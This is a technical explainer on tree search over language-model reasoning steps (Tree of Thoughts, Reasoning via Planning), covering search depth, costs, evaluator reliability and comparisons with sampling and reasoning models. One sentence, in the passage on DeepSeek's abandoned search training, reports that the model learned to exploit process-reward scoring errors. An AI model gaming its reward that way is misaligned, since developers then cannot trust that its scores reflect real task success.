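# Tree of Thoughts and Reasoning via Planning: tree search over a language model's reasoning steps, and how deep it can go

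## What a tree search over reasoning steps is

Tree search over reasoning steps is a way of using a large language model in which a separate program explores several lines of reasoning about a problem, drops those that look hopeless and extends the rest. Usually, the model writes a single line of reasoning from start to finish. Two methods from May 2023 made tree search popular: Tree of Thoughts (ToT), by a team at Princeton University and Google DeepMind, and Reasoning via Planning (RAP), by a team based mainly at the University of California, San Diego. Their search procedures come from much older artificial intelligence programs that played chess and proved theorems by generating possible moves and examining what followed from each. Each further level of a tree requires more calls to the model and relies on more judgements that may be wrong, so anyone who builds such a search has to decide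 how deep it should go.

### One chain, or many

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the user's text, called the prompt, and whatever it has already written, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. A sampling rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added. Some sampling rules extend several candidate texts at once, but they rank the candidates by how probable the words are, which is a poor guide to whether the reasoning will reach the right answer.

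A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out step by step before it answers. Writing out the steps raises accuracy on arithmetic and logic problems, but each new step depends on all the text before it, and ordinary sampling never deletes text. If the second step is wrong, the third builds on it. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) compares a chain to a search that explores exactly one path. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the revival of tree search to the fact that a single chain recovers badly from early errors and explores little.

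A model can write that its last step was wrong and start over. Reasoning models often do this, because developers train them to write a long chain of reasoning with such corrections before answering. But the wrong step stays in the text, and whether the model corrects it depends on which words it happens to produce next.

The simplest protection against one bad chain is to sample several. Self-consistency samples chains from the same prompt and returns the most common final answer. Best-of-N sampling draws N complete answers independently and returns the one that a scoring model or an exact check rates highest. Neither method improves the individual chains. If nine chains in ten make the same early mistake and reach the same wrong answer, self-consistency returns that answer, and best-of-N has only one good answer to choose. Each chain also starts from the bare problem, so a good opening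 in one doesn't help the others. A tree search can keep that opening and use the remaining compute to explore ways to continue it.

### Problem solving as search

The idea that solving a problem means searching a space of possibilities goes back to the 1950s. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon described their General Problem Solver at a conference in Paris in June 1959, and Computers and Automation (1959) printed the paper the next month. They called problem solving "the battle of selection techniques against a space of possibilities". Their program worked on any problem stated in terms of objects and operators that turn one object into another. In chess the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves, while in mathematics the objects are theorems and the operators are rules of inference. The program's methods generated far more possible steps than it could follow up,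 so a separate evaluation step rejected unpromising goals before the program pursued them.

Newell and Simon made this account more precise in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). They defined stating a problem as giving a test that recognises a solution and a generator that produces candidates. Having a good test does not guarantee having a good generator. Chess players can recognise checkmate, but nobody has a procedure that outputs only winning moves, so players generate plausible moves and estimate where each one leads. The candidates form a branching tree of partial solutions whose size grows exponentially with its depth. Newell and Simon also observed that chess grandmasters seldom examine more than a hundred branches, because their knowledge of the game rules out most bad moves before any search begins. The amount of search is therefore not a measure of intelligence. A solver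 that knows enough goes more or less straight to the goal, and needs to search only where its knowledge is insufficient.

ToT uses that division into generator and test. Earlier search programs needed rules written for the task or an evaluation function trained for it. ToT, introduced in 2023, instead prompts a general language model to propose the steps and, in a separate call, to judge them.

### The four choices in Tree of Thoughts

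A thought is a piece of reasoning text that the search treats as a single step. A state is the problem together with the thoughts chosen so far. Each node of the tree holds one state. The root holds only the problem, and each child adds one thought to its parent's state. The designer has to decide how to divide the reasoning into thoughts, how to generate candidates, how to evaluate them, and in what order to search.

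A tree search first needs the reasoning divided into steps, and the rest of the search depends on how this is done. Tree of Thoughts (ToT) uses a different unit for each of its three tasks: a word in a crossword, an equation in an arithmetic puzzle, and a plan for a short piece of creative writing. According to Wei and colleagues, fine steps allow more flexible guidance but produce more branches and require more computation, while coarse steps keep the tree small but give the search less precise feedback. In some methods with the coarsest steps, every node is a complete solution and each branch is a rewrite of it, whereas ToT builds an answer from pieces.

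The generator is the prompt or model that proposes candidate next thoughts from a state. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are about V^ℓ possible thoughts of length ℓ, too many to list even when a thought is one short sentence. So the generator proposes only a few, either by sampling several continuations separately or by writing a list in a single output. The number of candidates it generates from one state is the branching factor.

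The evaluator scores a solution, finished or not. It can be the same model, prompted to judge whether the state looks promising, a process reward model trained to score intermediate reasoning steps, or an exact check in ordinary code. It can also be a rollout, in which the model continues from the state to a finished answer, and the quality of that answer is used to estimate how good the state was. Sharon also separates the evaluator from the goal test, which only determines whether a finished solution is valid. The distinction matters in the arithmetic puzzle because code can check a final answer exactly, while judging a half-finished attempt may take a guess.

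The search order determines which state the program extends next. A breadth-first search completes one level of the tree before starting the next, and usually keeps only the best few states at each level. The number it keeps is called the width. A depth-first search follows one branch down and, if the branch fails, returns to an earlier state to try another, which is called backtracking. Monte Carlo tree search divides its effort among branches based on how earlier attempts through them turned out. Any of these searches has a budget, which limits the tokens, model calls or simulations it may use on one problem.

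### A small tree for the Game of 24

Tree of Thoughts is easiest to follow on the Game of 24, one of its three tasks. The player must make 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13, using each number exactly once and combining them with addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. A natural choice of thought is one equation, which replaces two of the numbers with their result, so three equations finish the game.

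There are six pairs of numbers and six operations on each pair, counting both orders for subtraction and division, so there are 36 possible first equations. Suppose the generator proposes three of them and the evaluator rates the numbers left after each.

| First equation | Numbers left | Evaluator's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | promising |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | promising |
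| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible |

The last verdict is correct. Combining the two 13s gives 26, 0, 169 or 1, and none of these makes 24 with the remaining 10. Combining 10 with a 13 gives 23, 3 (or −3), 130, 10/13 or 13/10, and none of these makes 24 with the remaining 13. A single chain that opened with 4 + 9 = 13 could not reach 24 unless it went back and changed that step. The search program discards this branch and keeps the other two, so the search has a width of two.

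From 4, 4, 10 the generator might propose 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4 and 6; 4 + 4 = 8, leaving 8 and 10; and 4 × 10 = 40, leaving 4 and 40. Only 4 and 6 can still make 24. From 6, 9, 13 it might propose 13 − 9 = 4, which also leaves 4 and 6, as well as 6 + 9 = 15 and 13 − 6 = 7, neither of which can lead to 24. The program keeps the two states that leave 4 and 6 and prompts the generator for the last equation, 4 × 6 = 24. The full solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24, which a line of code can confirm.

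A depth-first search over the same candidates might instead take 13 − 9 = 4, then 4 + 4 = 8. After finding that 8 and 10 cannot make 24, it would backtrack to 4, 4 and 10 and try 10 − 4 = 6.

Both surviving branches reached the same pair of numbers by doing the same two subtractions in opposite orders. Sharon points out that different sequences of thoughts can describe the same situation, and that a search could save a lot of work by recognising the duplicates. Here the program only has to compare the leftover numbers, but detecting duplicates reliably is an open problem when thoughts are free prose. Duplicates can also help. If the evaluator had wrongly rated 4, 4, 10 impossible, the search would still have found the solution through 6, 9, 13.

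If the generator lists its candidates in one call and the evaluator rates one state per call, the first level takes four calls, the second takes eight, and the two closing equations take two more, for a total of fourteen. A chain of thought uses one call on the same puzzle.

Whether the extra calls help depends heavily on the evaluator. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model finds a workable first equation 10% of the time and finishes correctly from a workable one half the time. A single chain then succeeds 5% of the time, and ten independent chains with a perfect final check succeed about 40% of the time. Now suppose a tree search samples ten first equations, picks a workable one if there is any, and makes four attempts to finish from it. At least one of the ten equations is workable 65% of the time, and at least one of four attempts to finish from a workable equation succeeds 94%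 of the time, so the search succeeds about 61% of the time. It also generates 18 equations instead of 30, not counting the evaluator's work. But if the evaluator picks a first equation at random, the search succeeds only about 9% of the time, far below the 40% for ten independent chains.

### Who does what

In ToT, the search program and the model have separate jobs. The program stores the tree, selects which state to extend, discards states and stops the search. The model keeps no memory between calls. As Sharon explains, each call must therefore include all the thoughts on the current branch in order, followed by a request, such as to suggest the next step or estimate how many steps remain. The model can't use what happened on other branches unless the program copies them into the prompt.

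Sharon lists four kinds of request: propose a thought, score a state, test whether a solution is complete, and check whether a partial solution is legal. If the task has clear rules, ordinary code can handle all but the first, usually more reliably. In Blocksworld, a standard planning exercise about moving blocks between stacks, a simulator can reject a plan that moves a block while another sits on top of it, before the search continues down that branch.

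ToT lies between two other approaches. In one, a user asks the model for a complete plan, with no guarantee that the steps are legal or reach the goal. In the other, the model translates the problem into a formal planning language and a classical planner solves it, which works only for problems that fit such a language. With ToT, the model can still work in ordinary prose, and the bookkeeping happens outside the model. The search also doesn't change the model. Wei and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning, where rewards alter the model's parameters. In a search, the scores guide work on one problem only, unless developers later train the model on the solutions found.

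*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) proposes RAP, in which the language model suggests an action and then also acts as a world model, predicting the situation the action leads to, such as the new arrangement of the blocks. Monte Carlo tree search then explores the resulting tree of actions and predicted situations.

### Four things called depth

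Search depth is the number of levels of thoughts the program builds below the problem, and the designer sets it. The tree above has a search depth of three because each thought is one equation. If the whole expression were a single thought, the search depth would be one and the method would amount to best-of-N. Sharon's survey includes a system that turns questions into database queries and searches token by token, so its trees have 30 to 100 or more levels even though the queries aren't especially hard.

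Solution depth is the smallest number of steps needed to solve a problem, whatever method the solver uses. The Game of 24, for example, has a solution depth of three however the solver divides the reasoning. Sharon distinguishes solution depth from the depth of the search tree, and adds that solution depth is well defined only where the task has a formal specification, with states and actions that can be listed. For a mathematical proof in prose or a piece of software, the number of steps depends on how the designer divided the text. In one method he surveys, a single thought can be anything from one reasoning step to the whole rest of the solution, so two nodes on the same level may be at quite different points in the work.

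Even with a formal specification, the number of steps in a solution depends on what the specification lists as an action. Sharon gives a Blocksworld example in which A sits on B, B sits on C, and the goal is to have C on B. The shortest solution takes three moves: A to the table, B onto A, and C onto B. Hao and colleagues treat lifting a block and setting it down as separate actions, so the same solution takes six steps by their count. A claim that a search handles "six-step problems" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a step.

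Usable depth is the greatest search depth at which going deeper still raises the success rate for a given budget. It may fall well short of a task's solution depth. According to Sharon, a task in ALFWorld, a simulated household where a program does chores through text commands, typically takes 20 to 50 actions. Such tasks are long-horizon, meaning they need many dependent steps, so an early error can spoil later work.

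Depth can also mean how far ahead the model itself looks, without a search program. One form of this is lookahead in written reasoning, where the model writes out what would follow from an equation before committing to it, and tries another if the result cannot reach 24. The depth is then the number of steps ahead it writes out. Anyone can read this lookahead, it uses tokens, and any error in it stays in the text.

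The other form of planning happens inside a forward pass, the single run of the model's internal computation that produces the probabilities for the next token, so it leaves no text to read. In this form, the computation already takes account of steps the model has not yet written. Suppose a model must answer with only a first equation, and it consistently makes choices like 13 − 9 = 4 over 4 + 9 = 13 on puzzles of this kind. We can't tell from the answers alone whether its computation worked out something about the two remaining equations or matched the numbers to similar puzzles in its training data.

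These depths add up in practice, so results are easy to misread. When the evaluator rates 4, 4, 10 as promising, it may write out a few combinations first or give a verdict immediately. Either way, if the verdict is right, the system has looked two equations beyond the node it was scoring. A search with a depth of one can therefore solve a problem with a solution depth of three if the model does the rest of the lookahead. Such a success is weak evidence about what a deeper tree would add.

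## Deciding whether a task needs a tree search

A tree search uses extra model calls to pick good steps. These calls are worthwhile only when a single chain often picks bad steps and those steps can be recognised before the answer is finished. A designer can check most of this before building anything by looking at the task and at how a plain model fails on it.

### What a suitable task looks like

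A task needs a tree search only if an early mistake ruins the answer. After 4 + 9 = 13 in the example above, no later equation can reach 24, so all work below that node is wasted. The writer of an essay can repair a weak opening at the end, so searching over openings helps less.

Tree search also needs a reasonably accurate way to judge unfinished solutions. According to Wei and colleagues, it does best where a program can check final answers reliably, as with numeric answers in mathematics or unit tests in programming. A rollout can then complete a partial solution and use that check to score it. They put typical gains in these areas at 10 to 40% over a single chain that always takes the most probable next token, and describe the gains in open-ended writing as marginal. If the scores are only weakly related to correctness, a longer search can lower accuracy, because it has more chances to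 find a wrong solution that the evaluator rates highly.

A tree search can only solve a task if the solution is short enough for it to reach. *LLM-First Search* (Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu, 2025) tested search methods on Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies and puzzles start with three, five or seven numbers. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ToT's breadth-first search at a width of five solved 82% of the puzzles with three numbers, 9% with five and none with seven. Monte Carlo tree search, which can return to states it has left, solved 100%, 60% and 33%. Going back helped a lot, but success still fell steeply as the puzzles got longer.

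Finally, a tree search is worth using only if plain resampling is not enough. If each chain solves a problem with probability p and an exact check can identify correct answers, then N independent chains solve it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 30%, eight chains succeed 94% of the time, so a tree search can add very little. The formula overestimates the success rate when p is an average over problems the model usually solves and problems it almost never solves. Resampling helps little with the latter, but a tree search might help more.

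### The 2023 results

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, deliberately chose tasks on which GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, did badly. For the Game of 24, they tested on games 901 to 1,000 from a website's list of 1,362, sorted by how long people take to solve them. At each of the tree's three levels, GPT-4 rated every candidate "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" three times, and the program kept the best states.

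| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Most common answer among 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Direct answer, revised up to 10 times | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| ToT, width 1 | 45% |
| ToT, width 5 | 74% |

In the best-of-100 rows, a game counts as solved if any of the hundred attempts was right. This is fair here because a line of code can check an answer. The model also had help in the revision row, where the prompt told it after each wrong attempt that its equation was incorrect.

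About 60% of the single chains failed at their first equation, because it was invalid or left numbers that could not make 24. This is the clearest form of the early-mistake condition. Many chains also failed later. About 40% survived the first equation but only 4% reached the answer, so about nine in ten of the survivors failed at a later equation.

The best-of-100 result is more informative about when to search. If a chain had the same 4% chance of solving every game, sampling a hundred chains per game would have solved 98% of the games, but it solved only 49%. GPT-4 must have been fairly likely to solve some of the games and very unlikely to solve the others, where another hundred samples would probably have helped little.

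Most of the tree's advantage over a single chain appeared at width 1, where the search keeps only one state at each step. The generator still lists several equations, and the evaluator picks among them. Success rose from 4% with the chain to 45% at width 1, although the prompts also differed. Keeping five states instead of one added another 29 points.

The generator mattered more than the evaluator, since a search can only select from the equations the generator proposes. With GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, in both roles, the tree solved 19% of games. With GPT-4 as the generator and GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, it solved 64%, compared with 31% when the roles were swapped.

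The gain was smaller in a creative writing test, where the model received four random sentences and had to write four paragraphs, each ending in one of them. With tree search, the model sampled five plans, voted for the best, wrote five passages from it and voted again. GPT-4 rated these passages 7.56 out of 10 for coherence on average, compared with 6.93 for chain of thought and 6.19 for direct answers. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, some of the paper's authors preferred the tree search passage 41 times and the chain-of-thought passage 21 times, and found the rest about equal. But asking the model to revise a direct answer up to five times scored 7.67, slightly above tree search. That is about what one would expect for a task where later edits can repair early choices.

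GPT-4 with a chain of thought already did well on two standard question sets. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, tree search raised accuracy from 86% to 90%. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require combining several facts, it raised accuracy from 82% to 83%. Each figure comes from 100 questions, so the gains are only four questions and one question, well within chance. Yao and colleagues attributed the StrategyQA result to missing knowledge, which the model can't gain by searching through its own thoughts.

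### What the search cost

On the Game of 24, ToT generated about 5,500 tokens per game, roughly 80 times as many as one chain. A hundred chains generated 6,700. The tree cost $0.74 a game and the hundred chains $0.47, or $1.00 and $0.96 per solved game. The cost per solution was therefore about the same, but the tree solved games that the chains missed. The dollar comparison is rough, because the tokens listed for the tree would have cost only about $0.37 a game at the prices implied by the sampling runs.

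Creative writing cost $0.32 a passage with the tree and $0.07 with a chain. Yao and colleagues say ToT generally generates 5 to 100 times as many tokens as a single chain, and *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) lists it at the top of that range. Other designs cost far more. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a Monte Carlo tree search that scored each state by playing it out to a finished answer. It used up to 20 million tokens on a single maths problem, about $100, and could take half an hour.

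Token prices have changed since 2023, but the cost ratios still matter, because the money spent on a tree search could instead pay for more samples or a longer reasoning chain.

### Trees against more samples

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared tree search with best-of-N on 23 sets of maths problems. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics generated the steps, and a process reward model scored them. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%. Beam search, a breadth-first search with a limited width, averaged 71.9%, and Monte Carlo tree search averaged 71.2%. Neither difference from best-of-8 was statistically significant. Beam search used about 2.6 times as many tokens as best-of-8, and Monte Carlo tree search used about 11 times as many.

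Results varied by test set. Monte Carlo tree search scored 32% on one set of multiple-choice science questions, against 74% for best-of-8. Without that set, its average is slightly higher than best-of-8's, 73.0% to 72.6%, which is still a tie, and it uses eleven times as much compute. It did better on the hardest sets, the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. It solved 8 and 7 problems out of 30, while best-of-8 solved 5 and 4. Three extra problems per set is thin evidence, but it fits the idea that search helps on problems the model usually fails.

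The same study shows that better results would have to come from choosing better among the chains. At least one of the eight chains was correct on 79.8% of problems, so the reward model's wrong choices lowered accuracy by about seven percentage points. A tree search uses that model at every step, and Cinquin and colleagues found that its scores were less reliable early in a solution than near the end.

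A newer comparison is more favorable to tree search. In *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced a tree search that can return to earlier states but caps the number of states it keeps at each level. They ran it on Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model, and averaged the results over two AIME exams, a programming benchmark and a set of logic puzzles. For a fair comparison, they chose settings for the other methods that used roughly as many tokens.

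| Method | Accuracy | Generated tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 39.4% | 22,100 |
| Beam search | 41.3% | 20,800 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 38.7% | 32,900 |
| Width-limited tree search, basic | 41.7% | 20,900 |
| Width-limited tree search, full | 45.7% | 29,700 |

With the same number of tokens, the basic version scored about the same as beam search and two points higher than best-of-10. The full version, which also discards branches similar to finished ones and stops when answers agree, used a third more tokens than best-of-10 and scored six points higher. More samples would probably not have closed that gap, since best-of-16 used 36,400 tokens and reached only 38.8%.

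However, these counts leave out the evaluator's tokens. Qwen3-14B evaluated its own work, reasoning at length before each verdict. Tree search evaluates every step, while best-of-N evaluates only finished answers, so including those tokens would favour best-of-N, perhaps by a lot. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting elapsed time and separate compute figures for generation, evaluation and verification, which would settle questions like this one.

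Elapsed time also matters. Independent chains can all run at once, but a tree search has to wait for scores before choosing which branches to extend. With a smaller model, Xu and colleagues measured 1.2 seconds per problem for best-of-16, 8.3 for their own search and 15.6 for Monte Carlo tree search.

Spending more tokens on a tree search does not always make it more accurate, which is the problem *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) starts from. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) describes one remedy, a Monte Carlo tree search that explores broadly at first and concentrates on finishing promising branches as its tokens run out.

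On the Game of 24, newer structured methods have passed the 2023 result. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81% with 15,300 tokens, counting a game as solved if either of two runs succeeds. *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 100% for a method that works both forwards from the four numbers and backwards from 24, and 93.7% for the next-best method. These figures compare search methods with one another, so they don't show how many of the games a current reasoning model would solve with the same number of tokens and no search program.

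An ordinary program can solve this puzzle without a language model. Four numbers allow at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences of equations, and the program can try them all in a fraction of a second.

### Trees against reasoning models

In 2023, a model used without a tree search rarely revised anything it had written, but that has changed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, with rewards only for correct final answers and for following a set format. During training its answers grew longer, and it increasingly re-examined its own steps and tried alternative approaches. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with a single answer per problem and no search program. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised that to 86.7%, so resampling still helps a reasoning model.

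Xu and colleagues' full tree search took Qwen3-14B from 28% to 46% on the same exam. The comparison isn't fair because R1-Zero is a far larger model, but its gain from training was much bigger than the gain from search. DeepSeek also needed the training compute only once, while a search needs extra compute on every problem.

DeepSeek also tried tree search and gave it up. Its researchers prompted the model to split answers into tagged steps, ran Monte Carlo tree search over the steps with a value model (a model trained to estimate how promising a partial answer is), and trained both models on the answers found. They planned to repeat this cycle, much as the Go program AlphaGo had improved through its own searches, but it ran into problems at scale. Text allows vastly more continuations than chess allows moves, and when they limited the continuations per node, the search could get stuck on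 mediocre solutions. The search also relied on the value model at every step, and a good value model was hard to train, so the cycle failed to keep improving the model. The team had similar trouble with process reward models. Steps were hard to define and grade, and the model learned to exploit scoring errors during training.

The method that failed in this episode trained a model through repeated search. People sometimes cite the failure as proof that tree search doesn't work for language models, but according to the same account, Monte Carlo tree search can improve answers at the time of use if a good value model already exists. Others have kept trying to combine search with training. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds Monte Carlo tree search into the reinforcement learning itself.

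Backtracking in text is also less reliable than having a program return to a stored state. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) shows the finished R1 model taking a wrong approach to an AIME problem and never recovering, despite a longer than usual chain of thought. In another example, the model finds the right answer to a long multiplication but then fails to confirm it.

The two approaches can also work together. Herr and colleagues tested o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, on Countdown puzzles with seven numbers. It solved 41% with ordinary Monte Carlo tree search and 79% with their own method, in which the program stores the untried options and the model chooses at each step whether to continue or switch to the best stored alternative. GPT-4o solved 33% and 47% with the same two methods. The stronger model gained far more from controlling the search, which suggests that fixed search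 rules can limit a strong reasoning model.

None of these experiments compares the same reasoning model with and without a search program at equal total tokens, which is the test a builder would want. Xu and colleagues turned off long reasoning in their generator, and all of Herr and colleagues' o3-mini runs used some kind of search. The evidence that tree search beats sampling therefore comes mostly from models that weren't reasoning at length, and the advantage may not carry over to models that are.

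### A procedure for choosing

Given this evidence, a tree should have to earn its place against simpler methods, in roughly this order:

1. If the rules are exact and the possibilities few enough to enumerate, write an ordinary program. If they are exact but too many to enumerate, try an existing solver before a language model.
2. Run the best affordable reasoning model alone on 50 to 100 typical problems. Stop there if the accuracy is good enough.
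3. Sample 8 to 16 answers per problem and count the problems with at least one correct answer. If that share is high but the selected answers are often wrong, work on the check that selects them. A tree would lean on the same check even harder.
4. For problems that no sample solves, read the failures. Missing knowledge calls for a search engine or a database. Early wrong turns are what a tree can fix, provided the evaluator can tell them from good steps. Test this on a few dozen partial solutions where it is already known whether they can be completed.
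5. Build the smallest tree that could work, starting at width 1, and compare it with best-of-N and with the reasoning model alone. Count the evaluator's tokens and measure the waiting time. On 100 problems, treat a lead of a few points as noise.

Tree search is most likely to win the comparison in step 5 when code can check each step exactly, when the model is small or answers without long reasoning, or when missing a solution is much worse than using extra computation. For most other work, sampling a reasoning model a few times is the better default, particularly when nobody can judge whether a half-finished answer is any good.

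## Generating and scoring candidate steps

A tree search can fail at a node because the generator produces no usable next thought or because the evaluator discards a usable one. How often each happens depends partly on how much text counts as one thought, so the designer has to decide that first.

### How much text makes one thought

Yao and colleagues suggest that a thought should be small enough for the model to write several promising and different versions, unlike a whole book, yet large enough for an evaluator to tell whether it helps, unlike a single token.

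The size of each step changes the depth of the tree even when the solution stays the same. A solution to the puzzle 4, 9, 10, 13 could read: "Subtract 9 from 13 to get 4. Subtract 4 from 10 to get 6. Multiply 4 by 6 to get 24." It has 24 tokens if each word, number and full stop counts as one. Suppose a search generates five candidates at each level and keeps one.

| One thought is | Search depth | States to score | What the evaluator sees after one thought |
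|---|---|---|---|
| a token | 24 | 120 | "Subtract" |
| a sentence | 3 | 15 | 4, 4 and 10 left |
| the whole plan | 1 | 5 | a finished solution |

The token tree is eight times as deep as the sentence tree for the same puzzle, and the word "Subtract" alone isn't enough to judge whether the solution is on course. If each candidate is a whole plan, code can check it exactly, but the generator has to get all three equations right in one attempt, and the search can't keep a good first equation when the second is wrong.

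It is usually best to divide reasoning into steps where something checkable changes. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, used one clause of a database query or one line of a Python program as a step. For mathematical prose, developers often split at blank lines, which is easy but gives steps of uneven size. Rules about what a thought may do also limit the depth of the tree. In the crossword version of ToT, a thought fills in one word and may not change letters already on the board, so the tree for a puzzle with ten clues has at most ten levels.

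### Sampling candidates or listing them

According to Yao and colleagues, sampling candidates separately works better when the possible thoughts are long and varied, such as plans for a piece of writing. Asking for a list in a single call works better for short thoughts with few possibilities, such as equations or crossword words, because the model can see what it has already listed and avoid repeating it.

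Sharon warns that lists often contain less varied ideas than separate samples, because models trained to follow human preferences tend to settle on a few likely lines of reasoning. A list of five proof strategies may contain no literal repeats and still consist of five wordings of the same induction argument. For a puzzle with 36 possible first equations, the main difficulty is avoiding literal repeats, so a list is a sensible default.

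Separate samples can also be very similar. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, ran a beam search on school maths problems with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They sampled continuations of each unfinished solution and measured their similarity with a text-embedding model, which represents each text's meaning as a vector. Most pairs scored above 0.95 out of a maximum of 1. Some of this similarity is unavoidable, since two solutions to the same word problem share most of their wording and may differ only in one wrong digit. But unfinished solutions with more similar continuations also led to fewer distinct final answers, with an average rank correlation of about −0.5.

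One response to near-identical candidates is to force variety, for example by penalising phrases that earlier candidates used or rejecting candidates whose embeddings are too close. Huang and colleagues instead reduced the search at states where the candidates were nearly the same. Their program kept only the few with the best scores and generated fewer children from each. With Qwen3-32B and Monte Carlo tree search on 500 competition maths problems, this cut the tokens per problem from 134,000 to 14,000, while accuracy went from 88% to 89%. This was their largest reduction in tokens. In beam search the reductions ranged from 10% to 42%.

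The program should also drop invalid candidates before running an evaluator on them. It can check whether a candidate is on the list of allowed actions, fits a formal grammar, stays within a length limit and is possible in the current state. For instance, 13 − 9 = 4 is well formed but illegal if an earlier equation has already used the 9. These filters matter most when the generator is weak. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) left the Game of 24 out of its experiments because a one-billion-parameter Llama model wrote invalid moves more than 40% of the time.

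### The per-step hit rate

A candidate step is right if the problem can still be solved after it. The per-step hit rate is the chance that at least one of the candidates generated from a solvable state is right. As with whole chains, if k independent samples are each right with probability p, the hit rate is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 30%, five samples give a hit rate of 83% and ten give 97%. At p = 5%, they give 23% and 40%.

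The formula is also too optimistic when p is an average. Suppose p is 60% at half the states and zero at the other half. The average is 30%, but five samples give a hit rate of only 49%, and no number of samples can raise it above 50%. Near-duplicate candidates are a warning of this, because they mean that the model puts most of its probability on one continuation. More samples are unnecessary if that continuation is right and will probably be wrong too if it is wrong, in which case a different prompt, model or thought size is more likely to help.

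Longer thoughts have more places to go wrong, so the hit rate p tends to fall with length. Measuring p requires states known to be solvable. For the Game of 24, a program can find them by trying every combination. For mathematics or code, the designer can cut correct solutions short, generate candidates from there, and complete each candidate several times to see whether any completion succeeds.

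Generating a correct candidate step helps only if the evaluator keeps it. If the model generates a correct candidate 90% of the time and the evaluator keeps it 80% of the time, a level of the tree succeeds 72% of the time, and the success rates of successive levels multiply.

### What the evaluator judges, and at what cost

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) distinguishes judging whether the current step is correct from estimating whether the solution will end in a right answer. The opening 4 + 9 = 13 shows why a search needs the estimate. The arithmetic is correct, but the puzzle can't be solved afterwards, so a model trained only to catch mistakes should accept it.

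The table shows roughly how much work it takes to score five candidates. The estimates use three samples per value prompt and five votes, as in ToT, and eight rollouts per state, which is a common number.

| Evaluator | Extra work for five candidates |
|---|---|
| Value prompt | 15 model calls |
| Vote between siblings | 5 model calls, each reading all five candidates |
| The model's own probability | none |
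| Process reward model | 5 runs of a separate trained model |
| Rollouts | 40 completed solutions, and a check of each |
| Exact outside check | 5 runs of a program |

### Asking a model for a verdict

A value prompt asks a model to rate one state on its own. In the Game of 24, the model can add 5, 5 and 14 to confirm that they make 24, and rule out 1, 2 and 3 as too small. Sampling the rating several times reduces the effect of random mistakes, but not of mistakes the model makes every time.

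GPT-4's verdicts were quite unreliable on some tasks. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compared its verdicts on finished answers, which should be easier to judge than unfinished ones, with exact checks. One task was graph colouring, which means giving each point in a network a colour so that no two linked points match.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
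|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld with disguised names | 0.5% | 97.1% |

GPT-4's overall accuracy on graph colouring was still 72%, because most of the proposed colourings were wrong and it rejected nearly everything. An evaluator can therefore have a high overall accuracy and still ruin a search. Even an evaluator with the Game of 24 rates can accept more wrong candidates than right ones when right ones are rare. If one candidate in ten is right, it accepts on average 0.79 right and 0.94 wrong candidates out of every ten.

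Rejecting a correct state can be a worse error than keeping a wrong one, because a search that prunes may never return to the rejected state. In the Tree of Thoughts crosswords, GPT-4 sometimes rated a word impossible on a board that was already solved, because it didn't recognise rare words such as "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum". Without pruning, the search found correct solutions to 4 of the 20 puzzles, including 3 that the pruned search couldn't solve in 100 steps. But pruning helped overall, as the search got 60% of the words right with it and 41.5% without it.

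In a vote, the program shows the model several sibling states together, asks which is most promising, and counts the answers over several samples. This suits tasks such as creative writing, where comparing two plans is easier than scoring either one. But a vote always produces a winner, even if all the candidates are dead ends. As Sharon points out, a vote also ranks only the states it compares, so the program can't use separate votes to choose between states with different parents.

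A model that evaluates its own output may also approve its own mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), Qwen3-235B, a large open model, wrote 12 answers to each of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. Returning the answer the model itself scored highest got 9 problems right, and returning its most common answer got 11. Choosing the answer favoured by a panel of four models from different developers, each of which had solved the problem independently, got 17, which was every problem where any of the 12 answers was correct.

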